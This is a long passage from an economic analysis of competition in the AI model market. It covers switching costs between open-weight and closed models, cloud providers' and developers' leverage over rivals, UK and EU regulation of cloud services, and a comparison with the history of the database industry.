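Taboga treats the premium for closed models as a sign of switching costs and other advantages. This is plausible for large companies, but high switching costs would be surprising on OpenRouter, which makes changing models easy. Its customers still have to adapt and test their prompts when they switch, but many already do that whenever they move to a new version from the same developer.

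*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that older model versions on OpenRouter lose share within each application that uses them. The decline does not come from new applications replacing old ones, so the platform's customers are willing to change models in software that already works. Large companies with thoroughly tested systems will probably move more slowly, according to the study.

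On any platform, a customer who moves a conversation to a new supplier loses the savings from cached text. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested the price of moving a long conversation from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model. At 100,000 tokens, the Qwen model split the same text into 38% more tokens, and its price per token was about 20 times the old supplier's price for cached text. Together, these differences would make the cached text about 28 times as expensive to send. But when neither supplier had cached the text, the new one was 44% to 47% cheaper. A customer can therefore avoid most of the penalty by finishing old conversations with the old supplier and starting new ones with the cheaper one.

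Switching costs should also matter less to the largest customers. Adapting and testing an application costs about the same whether it handles a thousand requests or a billion, but the saving grows with use. If switching cost $300,000 and cut the bill by 80%, any customer spending more than $375,000 a year would recover the cost within a year. Taboga cites a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

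Heavy users seem to be more interested in cheap models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones. The businesses using these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. But 96.4% of the platforms' users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Even after doing the work to adopt a second source of models, most still found the expensive ones worth buying for some tasks.

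### Do customers know something that the tests miss?

Closed models may be better in ways that standard tests don't measure. These tests mostly consist of questions with known answers, while a business may care more about whether a model keeps following instructions for hours, admits uncertainty or answers politely.

Open-weight models pose a further problem, because the quality of the service depends on which company hosts them. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models at competing hosts and found that the same model varied sharply in quality, speed and availability. One host's version performed nearly normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality or availability.

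A good test score for Qwen therefore doesn't guarantee good answers from whichever company offers it most cheaply. A customer could test the hosts itself, but that adds to the work of switching.

The price per token can also exaggerate the saving. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for each token it wrote and 40% less for each token it read. But Taboga reports that completing a standard set of tests cost only 29% less with Kimi K3, because it used more tokens to reach an answer. It also wrote less than half as many tokens per second as GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscriptions because it had too little computing capacity.

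Suppliers also differ in ways unrelated to their models' answers. Banks, hospitals and public bodies may need a supplier that accepts legal liability and documents how it handles data. A customer that downloads an open-weight model gets neither unless it hires a company to provide them.

### Or are customers badly informed?

Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believed using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. Others feared that a Chinese model would send data to China even if they ran it on their own computers. Both beliefs are mistaken, because downloading a model's parameters gives its developer no access to the customer's machines. Sending requests to a service in China is a different and more serious risk.

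In VentureBeat's September 2026 survey, 27% of companies could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they could not compare the costs of their open-weight and closed models. Some may unknowingly use open-weight models through applications they have bought.

Customers' response to price might show how well informed they are, but the estimates are hard to interpret. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison is across different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so their quality could attract as many customers as their price drives away. Price could then seem not to matter even to customers who watch it closely.

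Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. When a host charged 10% less than it usually did for a model, use of the model on that host was about 11% higher. Customers, or the OpenRouter software that chooses a host for them, respond to price when the products are nearly identical.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how much work moves between open-weight and closed models when prices change. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so he grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value ranges and followed their average prices for 27 weeks from August 2025. On his estimates, if one such range became 10% more expensive:

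- its own use would fall by about 7.8%;
- use of another product in the same group, open-weight or closed, would rise by about 1.3% on average;
- use of a product in the other group would rise by less than 0.1%.

Substitution within each group was thus about 15 times as strong as substitution between them. Resampling the data gave a range of about 10 to 49, so the ratio is imprecise but clearly large. Customers who wanted a closed model mostly considered other closed models, even on a platform that listed both kinds.

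The fall of 7.8% is less certain. It becomes about 11% if Lisk changes an assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter. If the smaller figure were right, a supplier could raise its price by 10% and both increase its revenue and reduce its costs, so one trying to maximise its current profit should already have done so. The estimate may be too low, or suppliers may have been holding prices down to attract customers they could profit from later, as in the theory of lock-in.

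Lisk's results are consistent with customers staying with closed models because moving is expensive, because the models suit their purposes better, or because they have never looked at the alternatives. Unmeasured quality probably explains most of the gap on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy and many customers are software developers who follow new releases. Ramp's data also support this, since the heavy spenders use both open and closed models and still pay for the expensive ones. Switching costs and poor information are likely to matter more at large, cautious companies, but no public data separate their effects there.

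### Cheap models gained ground in 2026

The puzzle has since become smaller, at least when measured by use. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models' share of US companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026. 观察者网 reports that use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold and use of closed models grew 12.1-fold, so open-weight models gained share without customers reducing their total use of closed ones.

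Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports a much faster change, citing Databricks figures in which open-weight models' share of companies' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. 吕 (2026), in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*, reports that by November 1, Chinese models had been used more than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row.

Few businesses account for this growth. Ramp found in September that only 6.4% of businesses paying for AI used a platform offering open-weight models. A few very heavy users can quickly raise open-weight models' share of tokens while most companies keep their existing suppliers.

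Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4% while their share of use rose. Their average price had dropped to about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳. At those prices, 19% of use produces about 4% of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore lose a lot of simple, cheap work without losing much revenue, as long as customers keep paying them for the harder work.

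Better models are one likely reason for the change, since Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models when it came out. This fits the view that quality had held customers back. But the change is also consistent with switching costs having held them back. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now use 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and that their use has grown 37-fold since February. Much of this work is new, so customers didn't have to leave an old supplier to place it.

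Companies still face obstacles in adapting open-weight models to their own business. According to 观察者网, 10% of AI developers do further training on such models, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those who did so relied on an outside partner.

### When customers have to move

Voluntary moves make switching costs look lower than they are, because the customers who can leave most cheaply go first. Suppose a cheaper supplier would save each of ten customers $100,000, but moving would cost five of them $50,000 each and the other five $500,000 each. Only the first five would move, at an average cost of $50,000. If a ban forced all ten to move, the average would be $275,000.

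Lindy's move to DeepSeek shows that switching was worthwhile for one heavy user, but it doesn't show what the same move would cost a bank. The retirement of Claude 3 Haiku is more informative, because Verint had to replace the model whether or not the timing was convenient. But Verint still chose to change suppliers, as a newer Anthropic model was among the finalists.

Suppliers can also force customers to reconsider by changing their terms. Ramp reports that by May 2026, Claude subscriptions no longer covered use through other companies' tools. Customers who relied on those tools had to pay another way, switch to Anthropic's own tools or go elsewhere. Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp still rose from 34.4% in April to 42.4% in June. The change did not cause customers to leave en masse, but a business that kept its subscription and moved some of its work to a competitor would still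 count as a customer in these figures.

A long outage would test whether customers have a second supplier ready to take over the same day. A ban usually leaves them some time to rewrite prompts, check results and get approval, while an outage comes without warning. At least 70% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also pay Anthropic, but they may not have tested its models as a replacement. A company that has run its customer-service agent on only one developer's models would still have to find out whether the agent works on another's.

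## Can cloud companies use their position to weaken independent AI developers?

A business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can choose between their models, but both may run in the same company's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing to independent developers, resell their models, and offer competing models of their own. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive market as one with many rivals at each stage and no company at more than one stage. The three cloud companies each operate at several stages, which raises the worry that they will use their strength in computing or office software to win in AI.

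### When would it pay to shut out a rival's model?

Suppose a cloud company keeps $30 of every $100 that customers spend on an independent developer's model, and $50 of every $100 they spend on its own. If it stops selling the independent model, some of those customers will move to another cloud. The cloud company gains only if more than 60% switch to its own model instead, since 60% of $50 is $30.

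Owning shares in the developer affects the threshold less than the customers' other business does. Suppose the cloud company owns 15% of the developer, about Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and the developer makes a profit of $20 on each $100. Each $100 that moves to the cloud company's own model then costs the cloud company another $3, and the threshold rises to about 64%. If customers who leave also take away $40 of profit on storage and databases, the threshold rises to about 80%.

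But customers rarely switch cloud providers. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated the industry for nearly two years. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers switch each year.

Customers can also keep their cloud provider and buy the model directly from its developer, in which case the cloud company loses only the AI sale. Wang and colleagues surveyed large companies and found that about 80% were comfortable buying directly, up from about 40% in March 2024.

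### Scarce computing power

A developer can't train or run a model without servers. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) consider computing power the industry's most serious bottleneck. By their figures, Amazon had 30% of the world cloud infrastructure market in mid-2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Electricity and grid connections are also becoming scarce, which favours companies that can pay for them years ahead.

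A cloud company that trains its own models has a reason to give its own researchers new chips first, and it may be able to do so without breaking any contract. Because the leading model changes every few months, an independent developer whose chips arrive three months late could miss most of its time in the lead.

Cloud companies' main reason for restraint is that the leading developers are enormous customers. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages nearly $17 billion a year, even though Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Anthropic pays only as Google delivers the computing, so delaying delivery would also cost Google revenue, and Anthropic could place its next order with Amazon or Microsoft.

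New developers have no such protection. There is little public evidence that a cloud company has withheld computing power from a large developer to help its own models. The evidence of rationing is stronger for start-ups. According to the FTC staff report, one cloud company could not serve some of them in 2023.

### Exclusive hosting and hidden fees

Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model is available only where its developer agrees to offer it. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models had only one host in late 2025, usually the developer itself. Google, for example, was the only host of Gemini. Thirty closed models had two hosts, and most of these were OpenAI models, available from OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic's models ran on all three large clouds, and xAI's on Microsoft's and Amazon's.

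Exclusive rights to a model attract customers to a cloud company, but the developer loses sales on every other cloud. A developer with enough bargaining power will therefore try to end them, as OpenAI did with Microsoft in April 2026. Google can still use Gemini to attract customers to its cloud, but this is ordinary competition and doesn't stop anyone from buying Claude.

Closed models cost almost the same from every host, so there is little sign of discrimination in their prices. But customers don't see how much of the price the cloud company keeps. If its fee on a $100 sale rose from $20 to $30, the customer would pay the same and the developer would have $10 less to spend on its next model. Anthropic is exposed to this risk because it sells so much through cloud marketplaces.

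### Prepaid cloud budgets

More of Anthropic's sales are going through cloud companies, even though customers have become more willing to buy directly from developers. Prepaid budgets could explain this, because spending on Claude may count towards a customer's commitment to a cloud company only if the customer buys through that company.

Counting marketplace purchases toward a customer's committed cloud spending helps developers whose models are in the marketplace, but it also makes them more dependent on the cloud company for sales. A developer outside the marketplace has to offer something good enough that customers will pay for it on top of that commitment.

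The CMA found that spending commitments were widespread and could influence where customers placed their workloads. But it concluded that the commitments did not harm competition in their current form, because other cloud companies could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar conclusion about free cloud credits, but warned that they could become harmful if they grew.

Those findings are about competition between cloud companies, and the reasoning may not hold for AI models. Google can answer an Amazon discount by discounting its own wide range of services, but a company that sells only models has no other services to discount.

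Cloud companies have a reason to list competing models, because customers will commit to larger prepaid budgets if they can spend them on more products. These budgets are therefore more likely to hurt small, little-known developers than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models customers ask for by name.

### AI inside office software

Bundling can keep out a better product even if nobody refuses to sell anything. Suppose a company sells office software for $30 per employee and an AI assistant for $20, or both for $35. A customer that needs the office software anyway pays only $5 more for the assistant. If an assistant costs $10 per employee to run, an equally efficient rival can't match that price without losing money. The bundler loses $5 on each assistant too, but can cover this with its profit on office software.

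Microsoft has the best opportunity to weaken independent AI developers, because it sells both Office and the Copilot assistant. Its shares in OpenAI give it only a weak reason to hold back. When a business chooses Copilot over ChatGPT, Microsoft keeps all of its profit on Copilot and loses about a quarter of the profit OpenAI would have made.

Access to data may matter as much as price. An assistant is more useful if it can read a company's emails, files and calendars, so Copilot could beat a rival that has a better model if Microsoft gave Copilot better access to that data. Some rivals say they face limits on how their products work with Microsoft's (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Microsoft says all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026).

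The best-documented case of such conduct involves older software. The CMA examined the prices Microsoft charged Amazon and Google for products that their cloud customers wanted, including the Windows Server operating system and the SQL Server database. For some products, these prices could be higher than those Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. The CMA found that this weakened Microsoft's two main competitors in cloud computing. The finding is evidence that Microsoft has used its software to gain an advantage in another market, but not that it has done so in AI.

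Wang and colleagues at a16z report that by January 2026 ChatGPT had considerably narrowed Copilot's lead among chat assistants at large companies. Some of Microsoft's lead may depend on customers not having tried anything else. In an earlier a16z survey, Microsoft's Copilot's net promoter score fell by 48 points after software developers tried Cursor, a competing coding tool. The score runs from −100 to 100 and measures how willing users are to recommend a product. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this being true more generally.

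### Who is winning the market for AI applications?

Menlo Ventures estimates that in 2026 established software companies received 91% of AI spending on IT tools, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources. Their share of all three had grown since the previous year. Newcomers received 96% of AI spending on coding.

Established companies may have such high shares because their software already holds many of the records that IT and personnel departments work with, which makes their AI more useful there. They may also have made those records hard for rivals to reach, but the shares don't prove that they did. Many of these companies don't own a large cloud, so the figures are weak evidence about Amazon, Microsoft or Google in particular.

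Sources disagree about whether start-ups or established companies are ahead overall. Okta, which manages employees' logins, studied access to applications at more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026 and found that AI start-ups were growing fast but that established companies still held most of the business market. A year earlier, Menlo Ventures estimated that start-ups had 63% of AI application revenue, up from 36%.

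Definitions probably explain part of the difference. The market total in Menlo Ventures (2025) left out AI features built into existing software. If a supplier adds an assistant to its office software and raises the price by $5, that $5 isn't in the total. The total therefore misses some of the AI that established companies sell, and the 2026 figures may too.

Coding is the largest exception to established companies' strength, but even there the ranking depends on what is measured. Wang and colleagues found in January that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool at large companies. Menlo Ventures measured spending eight months later, after use of coding agents had grown rapidly.

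### Model developers compete with their own customers

Most of the newcomers' coding revenue goes to model developers. Sales of their own coding agents, such as Claude Code, rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Other companies' coding sales grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, but their share of coding revenue fell from more than three quarters to less than a third.

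Many of these other companies buy their models from the developers they compete with. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme. Nine in ten of the companies were built around AI, and nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for models.

A model developer can squeeze such a company through prices. If a programmer's monthly use of a model costs $40 to supply and $100 at API prices, the developer can sell its own coding tool for $80 a month and make $40. An independent company that pays $100 for the same use can't match that price. It loses customers even if the developer is only trying to attract users with a cheap subscription. Anthropic's decision that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover other companies' tools, described earlier, makes this kind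 of squeeze easier.

A developer can also refuse to supply a company. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" on a competitor. But the reason Anthropic gave concerned OpenAI, not Windsurf's competition with Claude Code. The case shows that a developer can cut off an application maker, but it is weaker evidence that developers do so to protect their own applications.

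Takeovers create a similar conflict of interest. Cursor let its users choose among many developers' models. In May 2026, when SpaceX seemed likely to buy Cursor, Ramzanali and Wheeler warned that the deal would give Cursor reason to favour SpaceX's Grok models, and SpaceX reason to favour Cursor. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

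### Should developers have to treat all customers alike?

Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to ban unjust discrimination by model developers in price, speed or quality of service. Under this rule, a developer could not cut off customers because they compete with it, or slow down their requests while giving priority to its own applications. It also could not use its customers' data to copy their products. Governments once imposed similar duties on railway, telegraph and telephone companies, and Ramzanali and Wheeler think models are now just as essential.

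The comparison with railways may not hold, because a farmer often had only one railway nearby, while an application maker can choose among several developers and, for many tasks, open-weight models. A developer that cuts off one customer also gives its other customers a reason to have a second model ready. Application makers are least protected in difficult coding work, where few models are good enough.

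Regulators would also have to decide which discrimination between customers is unjust. Suppliers in most industries give large buyers discounts, and a developer that is short of computing capacity has to make some customers wait. A developer may also restrict a model for good safety reasons. For instance, it may first offer a model that is good at hacking only to companies that will use it to secure their software. But the OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud computing and cybersecurity, so regulators would need to judge whether a developer's safety reasons are genuine.

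Equal quality may be the hardest requirement to define. In the harness experiments described earlier, models worked better with software tuned to them. A developer that builds its model and its coding agent together may get better results than an outside company, which benefits its customers. If the law required equal results for everyone, the developer might delay its own product or stop offering its best models through the API.

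A narrower rule, requiring developers to give paying customers several months' notice before cutting them off, could avoid most of these problems. A company like Windsurf would have time to adapt its prompts and test another model, and regulators would not have to judge prices or quality. But developers could still squeeze their customers through prices.

### What have competition authorities done?

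Competition authorities have focused on cloud computing and office software. The most detailed findings come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded in July 2025 that competition between cloud companies was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. Amazon and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

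The CMA blamed this partly on egress fees and partly on technical differences and skills that staff can't easily transfer. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5% too high, this would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud at the time. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds, but expected it to become more important. Business spending on AI has since grown more than fivefold, according to Menlo Ventures, so this part of the decision may already be out of date.

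The CMA's investigators recommended that its board prioritise investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status lets the CMA impose rules on a particular company. In March 2026 the board chose instead to accept promises from both companies, which the CMA lists in detail:

- UK customers who leave can move their data out free for at least 180 days, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon.
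- This applies even if they move only one service.
- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- Amazon and Microsoft connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes the promises as non-binding, but both companies agreed to write the data fee terms into their UK customers' contracts, which gives those customers legal rights.

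By October 2026 both companies had dropped the fees for departing customers and begun connecting their data centres to competitors', according to Stanciuc. The CMA still wanted the companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that the regulator began collecting evidence on both problems in November. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

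The promises did not solve the problem of Microsoft's software licences. In March the CMA had seen no material progress on the licences, which was one reason it opened a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. According to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, the investigation covers bundling, default settings and limits on how well other companies' products work with Microsoft's.

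In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. If it grants that status, it plans to look early at the licences and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), the deadline for a final decision is February 13, 2027. Any rules for Microsoft would then need a separate legal process.

The EU has relied more on legislation. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, limits switching charges to the cloud company's costs. The version the EU adopted in 2023 bans such charges from January 12, 2027. Cloud companies may still charge customers who use several clouds at once, but only at cost. Under the act, Amazon has published the formats in which customers can export data from more than 200 services.

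The CMA also lists inquiries elsewhere. By March 2026, authorities in Brazil and Japan were investigating Microsoft's cloud business, and the European Commission was investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" in cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest platforms. In 2025 the Commission had accepted Microsoft's commitments to separate Teams, its chat and meetings program, from its office software. But Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

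In the United States, the FTC published its staff report on AI partnerships. Bloomberg also reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses.

Küsters and Kullas argue that investigations lasting three to five years are too slow for AI, where the state of competition can reverse several times before a case ends. They propose monthly market assessments and faster reviews of large AI partnerships. Stucke and Ezrachi also favour acting early, because keeping a market open to competition is much easier than reopening it. The OECD accepts that delay can let a few companies become entrenched, but warns that acting too early may hamper innovation.

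The UK's experience suggests that voluntary promises can work quickly when they cost a company little. Amazon and Microsoft gave up their exit fees within months, but changing Microsoft's licences, which the CMA found were holding back its main competitors, will probably require binding rules.

### Which AI switching costs do these rules reach?

Data-transfer fees are a small part of the cost of changing models. A billion tokens of English text take up about five gigabytes. At ten cents a gigabyte, a company would pay 50 cents to send that text out of its cloud. It would then pay $3,000 for a model to process the text at $3 per million tokens. The fees matter more when a company wants to move its archives closer to the new model. Moving 500 terabytes at ten cents a gigabyte would cost $50,000.

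The table compares the rules with the costs of changing AI supplier.

| Cost | Do the rules reach it? |
|---|---|
| Fees for moving stored data | Yes, in the EU, and for Amazon's and Microsoft's customers in the UK |
| Converting data and connecting services | Partly, through published formats and direct links between clouds |
| Setting up logins and access rights again | Not yet, but the CMA is collecting evidence |
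| Unspent cloud commitments | No, and the CMA did not find them harmful |
| Rewriting prompts and tools, and testing the new model | No |
| Memory stored by assistants and agents | Hardly, because there is no standard format for moving it |
| Giving another company's AI access to office files and email | Possibly, if the CMA imposes rules on Microsoft |

Regulators can't do much about prompts and testing, but they could do more about stored memory. Küsters and Kullas suggest that the EU could explore making dominant AI platforms give users complete, machine-readable copies of their conversations. The original conversations would probably be more useful than a model's summaries of them, judging by Goyal and Ray's experiments with agents' memory.

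## How far does the database precedent apply to AI models?

In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 podcast interview, the host asked Nadella whether one AI model might learn to do every job in the economy. Nadella replied that people used to ask whether one database could serve every purpose, and that companies ended up using several types. Microsoft benefits if he is right, because it rents out computers to run whichever models customers choose.

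Benedict Evans, then at the venture capital firm a16z, compared AI to databases before ChatGPT existed. He pointed out that Safeway's database doesn't get better when Caterpillar buys the same software. In *Ways to think about machine learning*, Evans (2018) expected the same of AI, because data about gas turbines doesn't help a system read handwriting. He thought each problem would need its own data and often its own supplier. That part of the argument has held up poorly, since one language model can now translate, write code and answer customers' questions.

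### Six features compared

| Feature | Databases | AI models | Survival of independent AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the customer's data sits | Inside the product | Mostly elsewhere | Less likely, because few customers are captive |
| How standard the interface is | One language with many dialects | Mostly plain text | More likely, because newcomers can compete for existing work |
| How fast quality improves | Slowly | New leaders every few months | Unclear, because leads are easy to win and to lose |
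| What entry costs | Often millions of dollars a year | Billions at the frontier | Less likely |
| Who owns the machines | At first the customer, now often a cloud company | Mostly cloud companies | Somewhat less likely |
| Whether a free alternative exists | Yes, but it took many years to mature | Yes, and close behind the leaders | Less likely for developers of closed models |

Captive customers helped weak database suppliers as well as strong ones. Ingres, for example, lived mainly on old customers long after it had become unimportant in the market. A model developer that falls behind has no captive customers to support it. The companies that hold the data still have some of their old advantage. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told Semafor that customers with well-ordered data in Snowflake or Databricks "will go faster" with AI.

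Because AI models have a plain-text interface, a newcomer can compete for a customer's existing work, although the customer still has to test the new model. In the database market, EnterpriseDB tried to win existing work from Oracle but stayed small. The plain-text interface also lets Google and Microsoft compete with their own models, so it helps independents only if their models are good.

A bank can run the same database for 20 years, but providers regularly retire closed models, which gives rivals a new chance to win customers. Each chance still requires somebody to pay for a new model.

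Entry costs are far higher for foundation models than they were for databases. Sun spent $24 million on developing MySQL in its last full year before Oracle's promises, while Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google alone averages nearly $17 billion a year, about 700 times as much. Anthropic's commitment also pays for serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but no plausible correction would close it.

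Renting machines need not be a large handicap. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, who joined the Nadella interview, said that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025. If so, its cost of serving customers fell from over 60 cents per dollar of revenue to under 40. Snowflake, which also rents its computers, spends roughly 30 cents. But Anthropic's figure excludes the cost of training models, and Snowflake has no equivalent expense.

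Programmers can keep improving a free database like PostgreSQL a little at a time, even if one of the companies behind it fails, but an open-weight model soon falls behind unless somebody pays to train its successor. In *The Great Segmentation*, the venture investor Tunguz reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Tunguz thinks Nvidia wants to prevent its cloud customers and the developers of closed models from controlling access to AI. As long as Nvidia or a Chinese developer keeps paying for new open-weight models, closed models will face cheap competition for simple work.

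Free software did not stop closed database companies from prospering. *Ways To Think About AI* (rootnodes, 2024) notes that Snowflake was worth $70 billion when the largest open-source database companies were together worth about $50 billion. It concludes that quality and cost matter more to customers than openness.

### Why independents might survive again

New kinds of work have repeatedly created openings for new database companies. *Building an AI-Native Company* (van Luijt, Harrison and Zhao, 2024) lists specialised products for documents, for measurements taken over time, and for networks of connections, all of which arrived while Oracle led the main market. The report comes from the investment firm Contrary, and van Luijt co-founded a database company, so both have reason to favour this account, but the history in it is sound.

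In 2025, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot lost share in the growing market for coding agents, much as Oracle had in databases. By Dylan Patel's figures, Copilot went from nearly the whole market to less than a quarter of it in about a year. Its annual revenue still roughly doubled, to around $1 billion, because the market had grown tenfold.

A company that wins a new kind of work can still lose it. Companies such as Pinecone built vector databases, which find text by meaning instead of exact words, and in 2023 and 2024 these were the usual choice for AI applications. Then a free extension gave PostgreSQL the same ability. Watson cites an estimate that Pinecone's annual revenue fell by 47% during 2025, although another source shows it roughly flat. Anthropic could face a similar problem in coding if the software companies' own models become good enough to include in products customers already have.

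Customers' fear of depending on one supplier also helps independent companies. According to *Databricks vs. Snowflake* by Foundation Capital, which is also an investor, businesses increasingly demanded data that they could move between products. Snowflake had traditionally kept its system closed and had to adapt. In AI, a manager at the French developer Mistral said that banks and defence companies liked open models because compliance rules kept them from using closed ones. Mistral has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells open models, although such rules do exist.

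Customers can also fear the leading independents. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how Anthropic blocked xAI, a competing developer, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic. A company that buys AI inside another product may therefore lose access because of a dispute that does not involve its own supplier. Like Windsurf's loss of Claude, such disputes push customers towards a second developer.

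Snowflake shows that a supplier can grow on machines rented from its competitors, and some scholars view the AI partnerships similarly. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that the partnerships most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms provide money and computing and smaller companies develop models. Asoni and colleagues add that a developer that gets computing at cost from a partner can train a larger model than one that raises the same sum from venture capitalists and pays market prices.

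Suppose a cloud company spends $60 to supply computing that it sells for $100. A developer with $6 billion can then buy capacity worth $10 billion at market prices from a partner willing to supply it at cost, but only $6 billion worth from other sellers. The developer gains as long as the partner's other terms cost it less than the extra $4 billion. Both sides knew those terms when they signed, which supports Barnett, but a developer with no alternative may accept a bad bargain.

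### Why the precedent may fail

Evans, who made the early case for the database comparison, has become sceptical about the developers' prospects. According to Fortune (2025), he said in May 2025 that models were becoming commodities and that the leading laboratories' only lasting advantage was access to huge amounts of capital. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he found no network effect or other mechanism that would let OpenAI turn its many users into a durable lead. He expected large companies and start-ups to try to reduce models to infrastructure sold at the cost of running it.

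A model developer that earned only enough to cover its running costs could not pay for its next model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in*, Evans thinks staying competitive may require spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. A database company in that position could cut development and still collect maintenance fees from old customers, but a model developer that cut development would lose its customers.

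So far the prediction of thin profits looks wrong for the leaders. Anthropic's margin rose in 2025 even as competition from Chinese open-weight models increased. Investors also remained willing to fund new entrants. Asoni and colleagues note that in spring 2025, xAI and start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever were raising money at reported valuations in the tens of billions. But independent AI companies rely on investors' confidence far more than Oracle did, and they can lose that confidence faster than they lose customers.

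Nadella described another danger as a "winner's curse". A developer may pay for a breakthrough that an open-weight model soon reproduces. A company with good data and a popular application could then adapt the open model and stop paying the developer. Sridhar Ramaswamy, Snowflake's chief executive, similarly predicted in Fortune (2025) that far more organisations would build tailored models in 2026 instead of relying solely on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

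Ramaswamy was partly right about usage but wrong about spending. Open-weight models gained a larger share of tokens, while Menlo Ventures estimates that the three developers' combined share of API spending rose from 88% to 95%. Index Ventures' *The Adoption of Machine Learning Will Resemble the Adoption of Databases* found a better guide to spending in the database market, observing that hardly any company builds its own database because buying one is much cheaper.

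The most important difference may be that a good model can help build a better one, whereas Oracle's database did little to speed up the development of its next version. Korinek and Vipra call this effect an "intelligence feedback loop". A laboratory with a better internal model does its research faster, which gives it an even better model.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead and its internal model makes its research 20% faster than its rival's. After five years its lead would be 18 months, if further progress did not become harder. But the rival can also use the leader's public model for its own research. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how much better its unreleased model is and how long it keeps that model back. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the best tools for this reason, though they accept that safety may sometimes be a reason not to.

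If this effect were already strong, one developer should be pulling steadily ahead. Instead, the OECD found that leadership among public models was still changing every few months in spring 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, because public releases reveal little about the models that laboratories use internally.

Independent developers could also survive while most of the profit goes elsewhere. In June 2026 Nadella advised companies to keep their data, tests and records of past answers outside any one model, so that they could change models easily. Javaid Sofi, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, agrees with the advice but points out that Microsoft gains from it. If customers can swap models freely, developers lose the power to charge high prices, while Microsoft still rents out the computers and sells the surrounding tools.

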